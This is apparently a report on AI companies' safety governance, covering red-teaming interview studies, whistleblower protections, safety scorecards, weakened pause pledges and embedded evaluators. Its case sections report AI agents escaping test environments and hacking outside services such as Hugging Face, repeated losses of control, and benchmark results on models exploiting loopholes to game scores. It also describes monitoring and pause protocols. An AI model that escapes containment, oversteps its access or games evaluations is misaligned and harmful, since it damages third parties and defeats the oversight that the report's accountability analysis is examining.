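Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China who work on or close to the red teaming of generative AI, which means deliberately provoking a system to find its failures. The interviewees included company staff, outside testers and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Ren and colleagues found that organisations marginalised some of their red teamers and that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after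 release. They trace such problems partly to organisational resistance and inertia, so these obstacles also occur outside California and outside work on fairness.

Ren and colleagues also cite a survey in which 98% of leading experts on artificial general intelligence agreed that developers should assess risks before release and bring in outside red teams. With such broad support in principle, disagreement about whether testing is worthwhile can't be the main obstacle, though the experts may still disagree about how much testing is enough and who should pay for it.

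*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one of those companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share is probably lower in the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject or thought seriously about it, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part.

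These researchers' accounts of commercial pressure resemble the older ones. In ten of the interviews, people mentioned money as a reason to release powerful models to the public, and a start-up founder said that AI companies have to show investors growing revenue because they need to raise billions of dollars every year. But in 12, people mentioned the risk of helping rivals catch up as a reason to keep such models private. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

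If that half is right, outsiders will be unable to test the most capable systems, and employees may be the only people who can report a problem. Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, but interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" for AI development.

The interviews with leading developers covered what researchers expect from AI, not how safety staff do their jobs, so it is unclear how well the older findings apply to them. Proving that harm was avoided is probably harder for catastrophes, because nobody can compile statistics on an event that has never happened. But several AI companies were founded by people who talk openly about catastrophic risk, so their safety staff may be taken more seriously than an ethics worker was at a social-media company in 2019.

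### Exit agreements and public warnings

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anybody's shares, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Until then, outsiders could learn very little from someone leaving OpenAI without complaint.

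Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned that month. He wrote that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman did not dispute this and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, and he knew his own team's difficulties better than the reasons for every decision above him. Still, his account matches what less prominent staff had told researchers about competing with products for resources.

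Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

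The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who is wrong about a danger could reveal trade secrets or give attackers useful information, and the company couldn't undo the damage. To limit this risk, the signatories asked for protection only where other channels had failed, and accepted that employees shouldn't release confidential information unnecessarily.

Anthropic later accepted several of these ideas in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety policy of the time, which promised to investigate anonymous reports of violations, protect the people who make them and send complaints about the responsible officer to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The evaluation gave the company 90% for its "speak-up culture", but this score is for written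 commitments. Interviews with staff who had used the reporting system would be better evidence of whether it works.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, when it launched in July 2026. That many signatures make it much harder to dismiss the letter as the view of a few disappointed former employees. The signatories may also have more influence than a lone objector, since one engineer in Widder and colleagues' study thought that managers give way when they fear losing a large group of staff. But the signatories are a minority of the people who work at these companies. Some of their colleagues may have agreed but not dared to sign, and others may have disagreed. An open letter is also weaker evidence of what happens inside a company than an interview is, because it records a shared position and leaves out the individual cases behind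 it.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. The *Right to Warn* signatories argued that this left a gap, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee could believe a model was dangerous without being able to name a law the company had broken.

California closed part of this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke another law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report on the investigation.

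The protection in SB 53 is narrow. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. It applies to reports made to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the press. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most concerns in the interview studies, such as a biased model or wrongly refused flood insurance, would fall well below that threshold.

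The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, whatever their job. Those rules can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

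## Scorecards that compare companies' safety promises with their conduct

Few employees of AI companies are free to talk, so interviews reach only a small number of teams. Graders can make a scorecard without inside help by turning companies' public promises into a list of criteria and checking every company against it. They can cover a whole industry this way, and other people can repeat their work, but graders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

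### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple a year later. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change. The government set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no way to monitor progress.

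The wording also left unclear which models the promises covered. The July version applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 among the models at that frontier. This could mean that the promises covered every model better than GPT-4, or that they did not cover a new model if a rival had already released a stronger one. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

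At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and would explain in it at what point a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

### How safety frameworks spread

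The dates are the best clue to why companies wrote their frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the Paris deadline, though xAI's was only a draft at first. The earliest frameworks can't be a response to the Seoul promise, but those from February 2025 seem to have been published to meet the deadline.

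Imitation is harder to establish because the Seoul text specified what every signatory's framework should contain, so the frameworks would look alike even if no company had read another's. If companies are learning, changes to their frameworks should follow new evidence about a danger. Google DeepMind's later decision to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company may be an example. But nobody has measured whether having a framework prevents accidents, so companies have had little evidence to learn from.

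The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU. Legal pressure probably explains much of this latest round of publications.

The institute found no framework at four other companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed the Seoul commitments. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, both companies were 16 months past the deadline they had accepted.

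Retreats from safety promises have spread too, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining everyone's frameworks. But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards to competitors' behaviour. The retreats fit both DiMaggio and Powell's theory of imitation and the economic models of racing equally well.

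### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and applies them to all 16 companies. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgements and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

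The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Even the average slightly overstates how well the companies did. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of these companies still got full marks. Without the four labelling criteria, the average falls to about 47%.

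Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit the individual scores.) A zero here is weak evidence of poor security, because a company may not want to reveal to thieves how it guards its models, and some of the signatories mostly use models that other companies built. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a reward can't attract reports unless people know about it.

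Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members, but they are also among the richest companies and the ones journalists watch most closely. The first seven signatories also outscored the eight that joined in September 2023, 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

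Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study can't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct. King and Lenox could test the effect of the chemical industry's code because they had emissions data from before it existed.

### Falling scores for transparency

Wang and colleagues based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI developers on 100 criteria, covering the data and computing power behind a model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition.

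Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced new criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Developers were most secretive about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

IBM scored 95 in that edition, far above the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which ranked in the middle. In the White House study, IBM had scored only 53%, below all six members. The two studies cover different years and grade different things. A company can document a model thoroughly without testing it for every danger that the White House named.

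### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades companies against what its reviewers think they should do, not only against what they promised. For the fourth edition of its index, seven outside experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

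| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Plans for extreme risks | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D | No |
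| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

Every company did better at sharing information than at planning for extreme risks. The reviewers also found that few of the danger thresholds in the frameworks are numerical, so an outsider can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. The reviewers could find nobody at xAI with defined authority to act on its thresholds.

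Critics can fairly object that the institute is a campaigner. According to Future of Life Institute announcements, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. One of its seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that lobbies for such rules. Of the 37 indicators, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects.

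The ranking doesn't depend on those two indicators, which both belong to the information-sharing area. Leaving out that whole area doesn't change the companies' order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud become too close to separate. The severity of the grades, however, may depend on the reviewers' own views. A reviewer who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence is unlikely to give a good mark to a plan to build it carefully. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

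Changes in grades between editions also need careful interpretation. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it failed to answer the survey, so the missing response may explain some of its decline. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer.

### System cards that came late or not at all

The White House commitments included a promise to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limits and its risks to society. Companies usually publish this report as a system card, which Google and xAI call a model card. In 2025 Google and OpenAI, which had made the promise, and xAI, which had not, each released a model without a card.

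Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks later, but outside experts said it had too little detail to judge the model's safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. Calling the release experimental is a poor defence, because the public was already using the model and the label did not make it any less likely to harm them.

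OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is the strongest of the three explanations. OpenAI already had more capable models, so its promise did not cover this release under one reading of the White House wording. Under the other reading it did, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4. If a company can decide for itself which models are at the frontier, it can also decide when its promise applies.

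xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. This broke no promise to the White House, because xAI had not signed the White House commitments. But xAI described Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have argued, as OpenAI did about its own model, that Grok 4 fell short of the frontier. The closest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card six weeks after the release.

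These cases are consistent with companies' incentives. A company that holds back a finished model until its model card is ready loses sales and perhaps its lead, whereas publishing the card late only draws some criticism. Companies could also leave details out of a card to keep test results from rivals, but that doesn't explain why a card is late.

OpenAI published its system card more quickly in November 2026. In *AI #195*, Zvi was already preparing a review of the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol while users were giving their first impressions. One quickly published card doesn't prove that the whole industry has improved, and by 2026 reviewers complained more about what companies had tested. None of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had let independent experts check its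 safety tests.

A system card published at release can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after some period of broad internal use. A model that could help the developer's own staff cause damage, or that could escape its test environment, is dangerous before its public release. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing, so its rivals may have done no better.

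### Cheap promises and costly ones

In the White House study, the same graders scored the same 16 companies on every practice, so readers can compare practices that differ in cost.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
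| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its tests cover every danger named in the commitments | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

All 16 companies earned the first point by joining the same government consortium. Reporting a model's abilities also helps advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government institute examine their models directly. Only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real influence, which is consistent with ethics staff telling interviewers that they lacked the power to stop a launch.

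Cost doesn't explain every shortfall. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap for a company of Google's size. Only two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Publishing one costs little, but it gives employees and journalists something to quote when the company fails to follow it.

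Some companies have also accepted demanding measures. Like Anthropic, OpenAI will now allow "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, as Zvi reported in *AI #197*. How demanding this turns out to be depends on whether the evaluators can see unreleased models and publish bad news without the company's permission. Support for a pause is a weaker commitment than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option, but neither has promised to stop first. They would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

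### Whether this is decoupling

Several of the failures above are not decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, which requires a formal policy that stays in place. Mistral and Z.ai never wrote the framework they had promised, and the companies that weakened their pause pledges changed the policy itself.

Those rewrites are some evidence against decoupling. A company that meant to ignore its pledge could have left it on the website, where it would have kept pleasing outsiders. Rewriting it drew criticism, so the companies presumably expected the old wording to cause them trouble, either because staff would insist on following it or because new laws might hold them to it.

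Late system cards come closer to decoupling, at least at Google, which left its public commitments in place while releasing a model that did not yet meet them. Whistleblowing at Meta is a clearer case. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped somebody from criticising it. For most other practices, there is too little evidence to tell. For example, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared, so the system could be working or barely used.

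### What the scores leave out

The graders depend on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify them and has to assume official reports are true. A careful company will therefore score badly if it publishes little, and well-written reports may earn a careless company a good grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

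Testing the models directly avoids some of this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to compare models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini did worse than Grok even though Google DeepMind had earned a C in the *AI Safety Index* and xAI an F. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read, giving way less than 3% of the time.

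A company's overall grade is a poor guide to how one of its models will behave in a particular situation. Model tests are also limited, because a good result doesn't show whether the company would delay its next model after a bad result. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests. Nvidia's model came last at resisting hidden instructions, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a favourable result.

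A company can also avoid a bad score on a scorecard based on promises by promising nothing. Apple got 13% for its White House commitments, while xAI and DeepSeek, which never made them, got no score. If journalists report only broken promises, a company can best protect its reputation by making fewer promises. The *AI Safety Index* avoids this problem by grading every company against the same standard, and it ranks Anthropic first despite the pledge that Anthropic weakened. But the graders set that standard, and a company that never agreed to it can reasonably ask why it should apply.

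## Case reports of companies that cut back or tightened safety measures

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing stronger models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, although no rival had agreed to wait. OpenAI closed several safety teams between 2024 and early 2026, then halted some of its most valuable training twice within three months. Case reports reconstruct decisions like these from company documents, interviews and court filings, and they sometimes reveal what the people in charge were reacting to. But they can't show how companies usually behave, and many of the documents are the companies' own explanations of their decisions.

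### OpenAI's board and its promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which had four years to do its work, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise covered only that supply, which would soon be a small part of a fast-growing total, and OpenAI didn't say how much the team would get in any one year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

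A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Their power to dismiss the chief executive was therefore the company's strongest internal check. On 17 November 2023, four months after the promise, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

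People still disagree about whether this was a dispute over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety can't supervise it, even if no particular product worries them.

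The staff letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, since many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But it showed that the directors couldn't use their power when most of the staff and Microsoft, the largest investor, opposed them. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

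### The teams that OpenAI closed

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, it told Bloomberg that integrating the group more deeply into its research would help the company achieve its safety goals. In October 2024 it closed a team that had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who had promoted OpenAI's mission to staff and the public since September 2024. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", and a spokesperson described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

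OpenAI didn't mention competitors in its explanations, although Jan Leike's complaint that safety had come second to new products suggests commercial pressure. A company can close a safety team and continue its work. Specialists who sit with other engineers may hear about problems earlier, as ethics staff in the interview studies wanted to. But they also lose a leader who can argue for computing power for them, and outsiders can no longer easily check whether the work continues. Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia would predict that companies can easily add a separate safety team, and they seem able to remove one just as easily.

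The Mission Alignment team is the weakest example of a retreat, because its job had more to do with communication than with testing models.

### Rules that depend on what competitors do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024, reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, lower safeguards at Anthropic would add little to it.

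A rival's carelessness is a fair reason to relax some protections against misuse, but a bad reason to relax containment. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will provide it, so once a rival offers one, a second makes little difference. With accidents, a second developer adds much more risk. If two developers each run a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%, nearly double the risk from one developer.

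The company that wants to lower its safeguards also decides whether the conditions for doing so are met. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would now delay development only if it both had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

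Competition was central to Anthropic's explanation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave reasons less related to competition, saying that the available tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that the political climate made it unlikely that a law would soon bind everyone.

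Kaplan, who works at one of the competing companies, was describing the collective-action problem in the race models. His argument could be both sincere and convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. It is also hard to test, because a company that never pauses alone can't find out whether doing so would have persuaded others to pause.

Anthropic added new duties in the same revision, including regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. One goal was to build an in-house system for finding ways around its models' protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for reporting such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that this goal was met on 6 October, almost three months early. This is real safety work, but Anthropic chose the goal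 and judged whether it had been met. Missing a goal also doesn't stop a release, whereas the old pledge was supposed to stop training.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Time he feared danger could now rise gradually without any single moment causing alarm. Vaughan described the same process at NASA.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped supposedly sealed security tests and accessed outside organisations' systems.

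According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

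OpenAI gave two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and began releasing the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

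Some of the changes were meant to last. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, but it now monitors all training and testing that gives its strongest models access to tools. If the system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas at NASA it had shifted to those who wanted to delay a launch.

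OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is one of the numbers missing from the economic models. If monitoring were the only safety measure and computing power the only limit on speed, a developer who skipped monitoring would be at most 1.2 times as fast as one who didn't, well below the 1.5 times that Han and colleagues assumed. The pauses added to the burden, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure.

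The summer's work did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, which is one reason internal tests can be riskier than public use.

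Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

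In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company lost one product and a few weeks of sales but kept its place in the market. Still, a bad test result clearly stopped a release, as safety frameworks are supposed to ensure.

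### Whether OpenAI had stopped noticing the warnings

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the break-in that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

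No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

By OpenAI's own account, its monitoring did not cover every test, so some warnings may never have reached anybody. For at least some of the missed signals, that is a simpler explanation than the normalisation of deviance, which they resemble. To prove normalisation, an investigator would need records of staff seeing an escape and deciding that it was nothing unusual. The eighty earlier losses of control would be a good place to look for such records.

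### Amodei's essay and Zuckerberg's dissent

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations after incidents of its own and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others to act. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

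Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed three days later. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can fix a fault without consulting its rivals, and a joint slowdown could break antitrust law. But a company that loses ground while it waits has an incentive to declare the fault fixed too early, and Zuckerberg's approach does not remove that incentive. He did join the other executives at the White House two weeks later, where he stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

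Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into future models. It may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

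Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Mathur describes only the training delay. A CNN story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a halt to general releases of new advanced models, but notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The lead over Chinese developers is usually 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that. In September, Anthropic had seemed willing to slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay is a larger concession than that position suggested, although the company could still make up the time later.

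### What the evaluators can see

METR started work inside Anthropic in October with access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

Accenture is an awkward choice to evaluate Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it examines. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant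 business with it. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit with its own funding.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and has a six-week on-site pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

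The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models, and whether anyone could detect the attempt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the organisation may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is important because readers could otherwise mistake a narrow inspection for a general finding of safety.

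The access is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports before publication.

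Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that the programme was voluntary, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. A company has good reason to limit evaluators' access, because they could leak what they read, but this was equally true when Altman made the promise in September.

Meyer and Rowan's work implies that companies will resist inspection. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is evidence against that prediction for now, though this could change once METR reports how much it was able to see. OpenAI's arrangement fits the prediction better.

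### The White House Accord

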